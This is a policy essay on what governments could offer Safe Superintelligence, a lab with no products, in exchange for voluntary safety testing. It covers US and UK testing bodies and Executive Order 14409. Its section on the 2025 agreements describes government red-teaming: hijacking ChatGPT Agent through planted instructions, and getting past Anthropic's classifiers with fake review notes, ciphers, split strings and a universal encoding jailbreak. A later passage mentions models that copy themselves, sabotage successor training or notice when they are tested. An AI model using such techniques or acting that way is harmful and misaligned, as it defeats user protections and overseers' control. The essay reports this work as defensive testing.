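# What governments can offer AI labs that sell no products in return for safety testing

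## Labs without products, and what a testing bargain must do for each side

The United States and Britain each have a government body whose technical staff test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. They try, for example, to get a model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and they check whether its safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to break them. Britain's testing body is the AI Security Institute. The American one is part of the Commerce Department and was first called the AI Safety Institute, then CAISI from June 2025, and CAISSI since autumn 2026. Testing is voluntary in both countries, so a developer decides whether to let the testers see a model, which model, and how much else to show them.

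Most developers that agree to voluntary testing are companies with something to launch, and a testing body can help them most in the weeks before the launch. A no-product lab develops frontier AI, the most capable kind of the day, but has no launch to prepare for because it sells and releases nothing. A government that wants to know what such a lab is building has to find some other inducement, meaning anything of value that it can offer in return for voluntary testing. It could offer several things, such as protection against spies or land for a data centre. It is less clear which of these a no-product lab would accept, and whether the government would get honest tests in return or only make the lab dependent on its support.

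### Safe Superintelligence

The clearest case of a no-product lab is Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Ilya Sutskever, who had recently been OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). Superintelligence usually means AI that far outdoes people at almost every mental task. On its website, SSI promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and describes its safety, security and progress as "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". The founders thus present the lack of products as a safety measure, since a lab with nothing to ship has no reason to cut corners to meet a release date. They do not mention that the same commercial pressures are a large part of why other labs let testers in.

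Investors have funded this plan generously. SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025, the second time at a valuation of $32 billion, according to the timeline in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, a page by the forecasting company FutureSearch. The chipmaker Nvidia invested in July 2026. Neither company published the sum, though Verdict cites a Bloomberg report of $5 billion. The Israeli business paper Globes puts the total raised at $7 billion in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), while FutureSearch adds up the three rounds to get about $8 billion. Both put the staff at around 50, in offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. In June 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy the whole company and SSI refused, after which Gross left for Meta and Sutskever became chief executive.

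The Nvidia deal is the one known case of SSI opening its research to a large outside organisation as part of a trade. SSI gets access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI hardware, and expects to multiply its compute (the processing power it can use for training and experiments) by ten within twelve months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), which draws on the company's own post. In the joint announcement, NVIDIA (2026) said it had entered the partnership "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". So SSI is willing to trade access to its research, but Nvidia had to offer a lot for it. Nvidia is also easier for SSI to let in than a testing body would be, because an investor who finds something worrying has every reason to raise it in private and protect the value of its shares.

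SSI also had more than one company willing to supply its chips. Alphabet, Google's parent, and Nvidia had both invested in SSI by April 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports that SSI ran mainly on Google's own chips until the new deal. A government that offered such a lab some computing time would be competing with two of the richest companies in the world.

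In late August 2026, SSI briefly seemed about to stop being a no-product lab. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides is among its investors, said that a first model would appear within days. Globes reported this alongside hearsay, including a claim that people close to Sutskever were already trying the model in secret. As of November 2026, SSI had published no paper, released no model and had nothing on sale. FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026) gives a 38% chance that the company stays completely silent through the end of 2028, making silence the most likely single outcome. According to the same page, Sutskever conceded in late 2025 that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve some gradual release. SSI may therefore launch something eventually, but by then the research that most needs outside review could be years old.

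SSI's website, its joint announcement with Nvidia, and FutureSearch's timeline do not mention a testing agreement with any government. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a lab this quiet could have signed one without telling anyone. FutureSearch counts SSI as the purest of the "neolabs", a wave of billion-dollar start-ups by researchers who left the big companies. It is hard to tell from outside how many of the others will also go years without a product, so SSI has to be the main example here.

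### How deep a test can go

A lab that agrees to "testing" may be giving away a little or a lot, because the term covers very different arrangements. In the most limited kind, testers get a login, send prompts to a finished model and study the responses, much as a customer would, but some weeks earlier. Most outside evaluation has been of this kind, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, published by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. Under more generous terms, testers may also get a version of the model with its safeguards removed, so they can measure what it could do for someone who had found a way around them.

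Developers can give testers deeper access by sharing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests on early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. In its reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI named the US and UK institutes and three private organisations as its testers. It wrote that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the candidates for launch. Checkpoints help testers see when a dangerous ability or bad habit appeared, but testing them is still part of the preparation for a release.

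METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, went beyond that in the exercise described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers), and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR examined each company as a whole, and it plans to repeat the exercise at intervals, whether or not a release is coming. In return, each company got a private report and decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. For a no-product lab, this is the first form of testing that makes much sense, because it doesn't depend on a launch.

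An embedded assessor has the deepest access of all, as an outsider who works inside the lab with something like an employee's access to systems, documents and staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a trial of this with four private organisations on 16 November 2026. Under the company's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers and researchers who did the work, but only as far as each assessment requires.

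The four have different jobs. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will look for signs that training rewards a model for undermining its overseers, and examine whether OpenAI's monitors would notice if it did. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Transluce has agreed to spend six weeks on site judging whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch things like deception and manipulation (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

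The terms on publication matter as much as the access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not do so because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so. These rules leave the company with considerable control, and many safety researchers said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls far short of what the company had promised. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had pledged employee-level access in September. The GovAI paper had also called for more, with continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Still, no outsider seems to have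 had comparable terms at OpenAI before, and a government that asks another lab for deep access can now point to a working arrangement.

Whether the extra depth is worth the trouble depends on where the risks arise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final checkpoint misses some of the gravest risks, because a company uses a model internally long before releasing it to the public. A model with bad aims might copy itself within the company's systems or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on procedures around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every place where staff use it. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety. Apollo sells services in this field and has an interest in the conclusion, but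 the argument is hard to dismiss for a lab like SSI, which uses its models only internally.

### What a launch date does for the tester

A release gives a testing body several kinds of leverage over a developer, none of which requires a law. One is timing, because the launch date sets a deadline for early access. The tester's findings can also go in the system card, the document that companies publish alongside a model to describe its abilities and risks. OpenAI reports its outside assessors' findings there "where possible and relevant". If a company that used to list government tests in its system cards stopped doing so, journalists would notice.

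The company also has its own reasons to want the test. If a flaw surfaces after launch, the company loses customers and may have to withdraw the product, which is embarrassing, whereas fixing the same flaw a month earlier takes some engineering time. Government testers may also know things about weapons or hostile hackers that the company's own staff do not, in which case they help improve the product for free.

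Refusing also gains the company little, because once a model is on sale, the testing body can open an account and run many of its tests without permission. Refusal only delays these shallower tests, and it annoys the testers.

None of this applies without a product launch. SSI has no system card in which a missing test would show, and no customers who might be put off. If it refuses access, testers cannot wait for a public release and test the model then. They may not even know that a model exists. The law does not currently make up for this, because the heavier duties in state AI laws tend to apply only above a revenue threshold, and SSI has no revenue.

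Large companies that sell many products are moving in the same direction. Some now keep their strongest models in-house for months, which is why METR asked specifically for internal models and why OpenAI's embedded assessors are to concentrate on models in training and internal use. FutureSearch cites Anthropic's Mythos as a model whose standing outsiders learned through leaks and expert assessment while it was still unreleased. Testing bodies have more leverage over these companies than over SSI, because they can appeal to the customers and reputation that come with the companies' other products. But they have little leverage over the unreleased model itself in either case. Whatever would persuade SSI might therefore be useful with these companies too.

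### When a lab will volunteer

A lab that nobody can compel will let testers in only if it expects to gain more than it loses. This is the participation condition, and it fits in one line:

B + pL > C

B is the value to the lab of whatever the government offers, and C is the cost to the lab of giving access. The middle term reflects the threat of compulsory testing, where p is the chance that the government would otherwise impose it and L is what the lab saves by avoiding it. A lab might consider L large, since compulsory testing would take away its say over when the tests happen, what they cover and who reads the results.

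The middle term, pL, counts only if volunteering spares the lab compulsory testing. If legislators are going to act anyway, or would exempt nobody, it drops out of the sum. A single small lab also has little influence on whether a law passes, so it may prefer to let others volunteer and still benefit if no law passes. SSI is outside the scope of much existing legislation, so p is probably low and most of the incentive to volunteer must come from B.

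C has three main parts, and each looks worse for a lab like SSI than for a company of OpenAI's size. The first is the staff time that access takes. Apollo's team of six would be small next to OpenAI's workforce, but at SSI it would mean one assessor for every eight or so employees, all of whom would have questions to answer. The second is the risk of leaks. Investors have valued SSI at $32 billion on the strength of unpublished research, and a visitor who learned the central idea could take much of that value without copying a file. The third is the harm from damaging findings. SSI has no customers to lose over a bad report, but it could lose investors and recruits who joined because of the word "safe" in its name.

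Labs try to reduce this last cost in negotiation. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before publication. That request is reasonable, and allowing such time is standard practice among people who find security holes in software. Other ways of lowering C are harder to defend. A government could make C very low by asking for only a brief look at one model and promising never to publish, and every lab might agree to that.

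For its part, the government needs real scrutiny. The testing must go deep enough to find serious problems, and the testers must be free to report them, with consequences if they do. Nearly everything that improves scrutiny raises C. Deeper testing takes more staff time and exposes more secrets, and a bad finding does more harm to the lab when testers are free to report it. A government that wants real scrutiny must therefore offer a large B.

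An invented example shows how much a government's security help could be worth to a lab. Suppose the lab would lose $5 billion if a rival stole a copy of its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so that whoever copies them has the model). Suppose also that the risk of such a theft is 4% a year, and that help from the government's security agencies would cut it to 3%. The help is then worth 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million a year. A grant of computing time worth $5 million is a tenth of that, and would make little difference to a lab that has just taken a reported $5 billion from Nvidia.

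The rest of the condition can be filled in with more made-up figures. If p is 10% and L is $20 million, pL is $2 million. Shallow testing costs the lab $4 million and deep testing costs it $12 million. The grant brings the left-hand side of the condition to $7 million, which is enough for a shallow test but not a deep one. The security help brings it to $52 million, so the lab would accept either test.

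So far, the benefit has not depended on what the testers find. Suppose instead that it ends after a bad finding, because the officials who grant it do not want to be seen helping a lab with a dangerous model. Suppose also that deep tests find something serious 20% of the time and shallow ones 5% of the time. Allowing deep tests then raises the lab's chance of losing $50 million by 15 percentage points, adding $7.5 million to its expected loss. The table shows this calculation for both offers, assuming that the lab loses the whole year's benefit after a bad finding.

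| Offer and depth of test | Expected benefit | Net gain to the lab (benefit + pL − C) |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million grant, shallow | $4.75 million | $2.75 million |
| $5 million grant, deep | $4 million | −$6 million |
| $50 million security help, shallow | $47.5 million | $45.5 million |
| $50 million security help, deep | $40 million | $30 million |

The lab still comes out $30 million ahead with deep tests and security help, so the government can have deep tests if it insists on them. But if the lab has any say, it will steer towards the shallow test, partly because it fears losing the benefit. The expected loss from permitting the deep test grows with the offer. It is only $750,000 under the grant and ten times that under the security help. If one bad result ends the help for good, the expected loss over five years of protection, ignoring interest, rises to $37.5 million. An offer large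 enough to persuade the lab to accept testing therefore also gives it a strong reason to limit what testers see.

A benefit that can end gives a lab a reason to make its models safer before the testers arrive, which a permanent benefit does not. But a lab can also reduce the chance of a bad finding by keeping the testers away from a problem, which is often easier than fixing it. The threat of losing the benefit also discourages the labs that the government most needs to test. With the numbers above, a lab that privately put the chance of a serious finding over 80% would turn down the deep test even with the security help on offer. A benefit that ended only when a lab hid a problem or refused to fix it would avoid most of this, provided that the rule was written down beforehand and applied by someone other than the lab's friends in government.

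Without such a rule, officials make the decision, and the relationship can become one of patronage, in which a lab's benefits depend on staying in officials' favour rather than on what the tests find. A favoured lab keeps its protection after an alarming result because the officials who chose it would rather not hear about it, while a lab out of favour can lose all its benefits even after a clean result. Both learn to please officials first, and the tests become a formality that suits labs and officials alike. Inducements to a lab without products are especially open to this, since no customer or competitor can try the model and contradict the official account.

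Governments have often traded benefits for access or cooperation, first with arms makers and polluting factories and later with AI companies. Three questions help in judging what each arrangement would be worth with a lab like SSI. Can a lab use the offer without a product, or does it help only with launching one? Does the lab want the offer enough to accept the burden of real access, given what private investors already supply? Would the lab keep the benefit after a bad test result, and if so, would that be because a rule protects it or because an official does?

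## Expert testing in return for early access: the US agreements

The American testing body has offered companies much the same trade since 2024. Companies give its staff early access to new models, and the staff report any problems they find.

In August 2024 the centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department measurement agency that houses the centre, described the terms in its announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Under both memoranda, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release. It would also work with each company on ways to measure and reduce risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

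OpenAI had a further reason to sign, because a company with customers in every state would much rather deal with one set of testers than with several. Altman wrote at the time that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level", as SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reported. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* has since called for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems under a single national regime. SSI would gain little from a single set of testers, because it falls outside most of the state rules.

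The memoranda survived a change of government. When Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the institute in June 2025, he complained that censorship and regulation had long been imposed under the guise of national security and promised that they would no longer limit innovators, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The centre carried on testing, though many people had expected it to give up safety work, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier deals to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not explain which terms had changed. A spokesperson confirmed only that the partnerships with OpenAI and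 Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). All five companies with agreements sell products.

### What the companies show and what they learn

Under the 2026 agreements, the centre can test models before and after release and do related research. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

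The centre also brings in experts from several government agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). These experts may join in the tests and regularly give feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Some of the most useful questions about weapons would reveal secrets, so officials cannot type them into an ordinary computer at an AI company.

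The best public evidence of what companies get in return comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on the same day in September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for users. CAISI staff used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked it after its release in July.

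The testers found two fairly traditional security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. At first they thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because the product's other protections would block them. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. The combination got past the protections in about half of attempts. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user was logged in. The testers used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

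Anthropic protects its models with Constitutional Classifiers, filters that look for attempts to get dangerous help out of a model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several ways government testers got past them. The testers added a false note claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, wrote requests in cipher, and broke a harmful string into pieces that looked innocent on their own. They also built a system that improved attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) into a strong one.

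Anthropic patched the false-note weakness and improved its detection of disguised requests. It made a larger change after the testers developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different harmful requests. The jailbreak encoded conversations so that the filters missed them, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack.

To make this possible, Anthropic gave the testers models with every level of protection from none to full, early versions of the filters, documents on how the safeguards worked, and a list of known weaknesses. The testers could also see the score the filters gave each attempt, so they could tell whether they were getting closer to getting past them. Anthropic credits the American and British testers jointly, so outsiders can't tell how much of this work the US centre did. OpenAI credits them separately, the Americans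 for the work on agents and the British for the work on biological safeguards.

The companies wrote these accounts and had good reason to look cooperative. NIST approvingly pointed readers to both posts two weeks later in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). But the flaws the companies describe are specific and somewhat embarrassing, and it is hard to see why either company would invent them. The centre's staff clearly found flaws that the companies had missed.

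### What a lab with no users could take

Nearly all of this help protects customers from attackers or the public from customers who misuse the model, and SSI has no customers. A filter that stops strangers from extracting instructions for making a pathogen is of little use to a lab where only about 50 employees can prompt the model.

The work on agent hijacking might carry over better to a lab with no products. If the lab's own agents read web pages or outside code while running experiments, an attacker could plant instructions there as easily as on a page that ChatGPT Agent visits. The target would be the lab's research rather than a customer's email. The lab could therefore use the same kind of team that attacked ChatGPT Agent, if it let them attack its internal systems. That would mean showing outsiders how those systems work, which is much of what a secretive lab wants to hide. Private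 security firms also offer to break into their clients' systems, and a lab with billions of dollars can hire them on its own terms.

SSI cannot hire anyone to tell it what the government knows about nuclear weapons. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, on a filter that spots attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the filter is already running on conversations with Claude and appears to work well. SSI has no such conversations to filter, but the knowledge behind the filter could still be useful to it. Somebody has to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is a real step towards building one, and only people with access to secret designs can do that reliably. The same is true of some methods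 for breaking into computer networks.

A lab that learned from such a test that its model was dangerous could guard the model more closely, restrict which employees used it, or hold off on training a stronger one. Founders who are sincere about safety would value that, but probably less than help with the problem SSI was set up to solve, which is how to make superintelligence safe. The centre has some of the right staff to help, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend). But its official remit, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Super intelligence" in the centre's new name is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general and does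 not reflect a special interest in labs like SSI. The same remit describes the centre as industry's main contact for testing "commercial" systems.

The public terms don't exclude a lab that never releases anything. The centre has completed tests on some leading models that were still unreleased in May 2026. It also publishes guidance that a no-product lab could use. By December 2026 NIST had issued practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, and was seeking comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model helps someone do a task. Anyone can read this guidance for free, so it gives a lab no reason to agree to testing.

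The government also learns from testing what a lab has, which may worry a no-product lab more than the staff time. In mid-2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and later let the company reopen access. The centre seems to have tested the blocked model only days before it went offline, according to Transformer's July analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its results apparently had little influence on the decision. Even so, a lab that has never told anyone how capable its models are might prefer that officials with such powers did not find out. Export controls could hurt even a company that exports nothing if they stopped its staff abroad, such as those in SSI's Tel Aviv office, from using a model.

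In the participation condition, expert testing has a modest B for a lab like SSI, mostly weapons and cyber knowledge, and a C that includes the usual risk of leaks and a new risk of government control. Expert testing alone would be hard to sell to such a lab.

### Money and leadership

Even if SSI agreed to testing, the centre might not have the means to do it properly. Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. It reports that the British body has almost six times that budget and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and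 $90 million.

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first memoranda. With so few staff, most of these were probably quite short. Deeper work costs far more. Apollo Research's trial inside OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years. Assuming each person-year costs $500,000 with computing and overheads, which is plausible for this field, each such assessment costs $1 million. The centre could do ten a year if it spent its whole regular budget on them and dropped its research, its guidance and its tests of Chinese models.

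The UK institute already seems to do more of the useful work than the US centre. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and those Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable both listed several weaknesses discovered by the UK institute and none by the US centre. A company deciding which institute to give early access would notice the difference, although the US centre may have found weaknesses that are classified or that the companies left out for other reasons.

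A House bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed, and would write its duties into law. An earlier draft of a different bill would have authorised $100 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do roughly what it does now, but slightly more of it and slightly better. The legal duties could matter more than the extra money, because the centre currently depends on whoever runs the Commerce Department and the White House to let it do its job.

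The changes of director in 2026 show how much that matters. Collin Burns, a well-regarded researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the centre's director in April, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall took over, signed off on the May agreements and resigned in July after three months, as SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reported. Since then Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been the centre's acting director, and it still had no permanent director in November.

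A company can accept a small testing body if it trusts the people there. Testing a secretive lab's internal models would take months of negotiation and then months of work, all under rules about who may learn what. A director's promise of confidentiality gives the lab little assurance if the director may be gone within months. If a director can lose the job because of a former employer, any lab may reasonably wonder whether its own connections will affect how officials treat its results.

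### The halt to public reports

The centre had published very little even before it was told to stop. NIST lists four reports on particular models up to June 2026. Two cover joint tests with the British institute before the launch of American models in 2024, including NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The other two, from September 2025 and May 2026, cover models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Even if all four count towards the total of more than 40 evaluations, the public has seen fewer than one in ten.

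On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The pause was to last while the government carried out the new Executive Order 14409, which among other things set up a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of frontier models. The centre would keep testing internally and working with other agencies. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

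The officials had a plausible reason for the pause. They were increasingly worried that models like Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report on a model's abilities, or on ways around its safeguards, could help attackers. But a testing body can deal with this risk by waiting for a fix and leaving out the details, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their 2025 posts. A general pause also holds back results that would be of no use to attackers.

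Members of both parties objected. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, asking them to let the centre publish where possible. Budd (2026) supported a role for the National Security Agency, but argued that published findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to justify the departure of both directors, the removal of documents about the testing agreements from the department's website, and the block on reports. Khanna (2026) also complained that the centre's recent reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told it to study both in its AI Action Plan.

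As that complaint implies, the halt was not complete. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre's report on another Chinese model, is dated 8 July, a month after the Journal's story, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. Later that month the centre and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. American models appear in the GLM-5.2 report only for comparison, and NIST's list has no report devoted to an American model after the two joint tests of 2024. The order of June 2026 therefore seems to have confirmed the centre's existing practice more than it changed it. The centre had already gone about eighteen months without publishing its own report on an American model, and in that time the public learned of its findings mainly when the companies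 chose to describe them.

This secrecy is attractive to a no-product lab such as SSI. Fear of a damaging public report is a large part of C, and the centre removes most of that fear by never publishing anything about American companies. But the secrecy also removes much of the reason to want the test. If the centre found something alarming in a model that nobody outside SSI could try, the public would have no way to learn of it, and no law obliges SSI or any federal official to act on the centre's advice.

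### Closer to the White House

Over the same months, the centre moved closer to the president's staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that in October 2026 the administration was planning to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the transfer necessary. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre about six months earlier, so they may already have been managing it when Budd asked them to let it publish.

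The Associated Press gave a slightly different account in November. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect staff still at the centre, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre formally remains part of the Commerce Department. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the arrangement.

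Critics fear that politics will influence decisions on matters as serious as bioweapons, and that someone will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in this field. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but an informal arrangement would make such a change hard to detect. Congress may have no written order to request, and the centre's reports on American companies are not public.

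Others think the move could help, since an office near the president may get more attention and perhaps more money. The argument about attention is serious. When the administration blocked Mythos and Fable, the centre had technical staff who understood the models, but the decision went to people with influence over the president. Testers who work near those people have a better chance of being heard. The argument about money is weaker, because Congress sets the budget. The White House could ask for an increase, but the House bill would provide one, along with a legal footing that no informal arrangement can give.

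The move's effect on a lab's willingness to volunteer would depend on the lab. Cairncross and Kratsios have much more power to help or harm a company than a measurement agency does. A lab on good terms with the White House might be glad to have them see its results. Anthropic, whose former employee lost the director's job after four days, has less reason to welcome this, although its agreement was still in force in May.

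## A say in the rules: Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

Since June 2026 the American government has also offered AI developers a part in deciding how it reviews new models. The offer is in section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order directs officials to work with developers to design a voluntary review of models with strong hacking abilities. A company that launches several models a year has good reason to want to help design it. A no-product lab might want to as well, because rules that suit its larger rivals could one day apply to it. However, the review has to accommodate a lab with nothing to launch.

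### How the review works

The order gave three departments 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury, Homeland Security (acting through CISA, its cyber defence agency) and the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and helps protect the government's secret networks. The Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre, had only an advisory role, through the director of NIST.

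The departments first had to build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for how good a model is at cyber work such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and choose the threshold a model must pass to become a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Only cyber abilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that had learned to deceive its developers, would not be covered unless its cyber abilities also passed the threshold.

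A developer can then ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered. If it is, the developer can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". It can also help the government choose those partners, which are organisations that get the model early, mainly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Presumably they can then find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have a tool as good. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as places that might use covered models.

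If a company wants to give its new model to a group of banks on 1 October, government testers could start on 1 September at the earliest on this timetable. They would have to report any problems quickly for the company to fix them in time. Section 3 does not let the government postpone the release if the testers find something alarming.

Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. For a lab deciding whether to volunteer, this lowers p, the chance of compulsory testing, and so weakens one of its reasons to take part. But the assurance covers only section 3. The order also leaves departments' powers under other laws unchanged, and the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable showed how strong those powers can be. Congress could also still pass a licensing law.

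### A model with no launch date

SSI could enter the first stage of this process because the order lets a developer ask about a model under development and does not require a release plan. Officials would presumably have to run the benchmark on the model to answer, so even this stage would involve some kind of cyber test.

The next stage does not fit SSI. The 30 days count back from the date the developer plans to release the model to partners. SSI has no such date, so the government's access would never fall due. Officials could know about a covered model for years while it stayed inside the lab, with no further arrangement for testing it. Because the scheme is voluntary, SSI and the government could agree on another timetable, but they could have done that without the order.

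The order does not define "release" or "trusted partner". SSI has already given Nvidia, one of its investors, access to its research. If it let Nvidia's engineers run a covered model, officials might call that a release to a partner and ask for their 30 days first. SSI could reply that sharing a model with an investor under a confidentiality agreement is not a release. The framework that officials wrote to carry out the order may settle this, but it is secret.

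### What SSI would gain

An early ruling saves a company with a launch coming from an expensive surprise, because the company can plan around the 30 days and tell its first customers when to expect the model. SSI would instead gain a measurement of its model on tests it could not build itself. But the order provides for sharing results only "as appropriate", and the NSA would see them too. SSI might reasonably prefer to run the public hacking benchmarks on its own computers and keep the results to itself.

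Helping choose trusted partners is valuable to a company that sells AI, because banks and utilities that try a model early may later become customers. SSI has nothing to sell them and would have to start releasing models to take up this part of the offer.

The promised protections matter more to SSI than either of these. The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, and how officials may use and disclose what they see. That list covers most of what a secretive lab fears from outside testers. The protections reduce C, the downside of letting testers in, but don't give the lab anything new.

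In the earlier invented example, the lab would accept deep testing only for an offer worth more than $10 million. If the risk of leaks accounts for $8 million of the cost of that testing, and good protections remove this risk completely, the government needs to offer only a little over $2 million.

The order is a weak basis for that much confidence, though. It does not explain what counts as appropriate, and under section 5 it creates no right or benefit enforceable in court, so SSI could not sue under it if an official leaked the company's central idea. A signed confidentiality agreement might protect SSI better. The framework may provide for one, but SSI would need to read the framework to find out.

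### A framework that few have read

Officials finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August 2026. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final and that industry partners would come to discuss it the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

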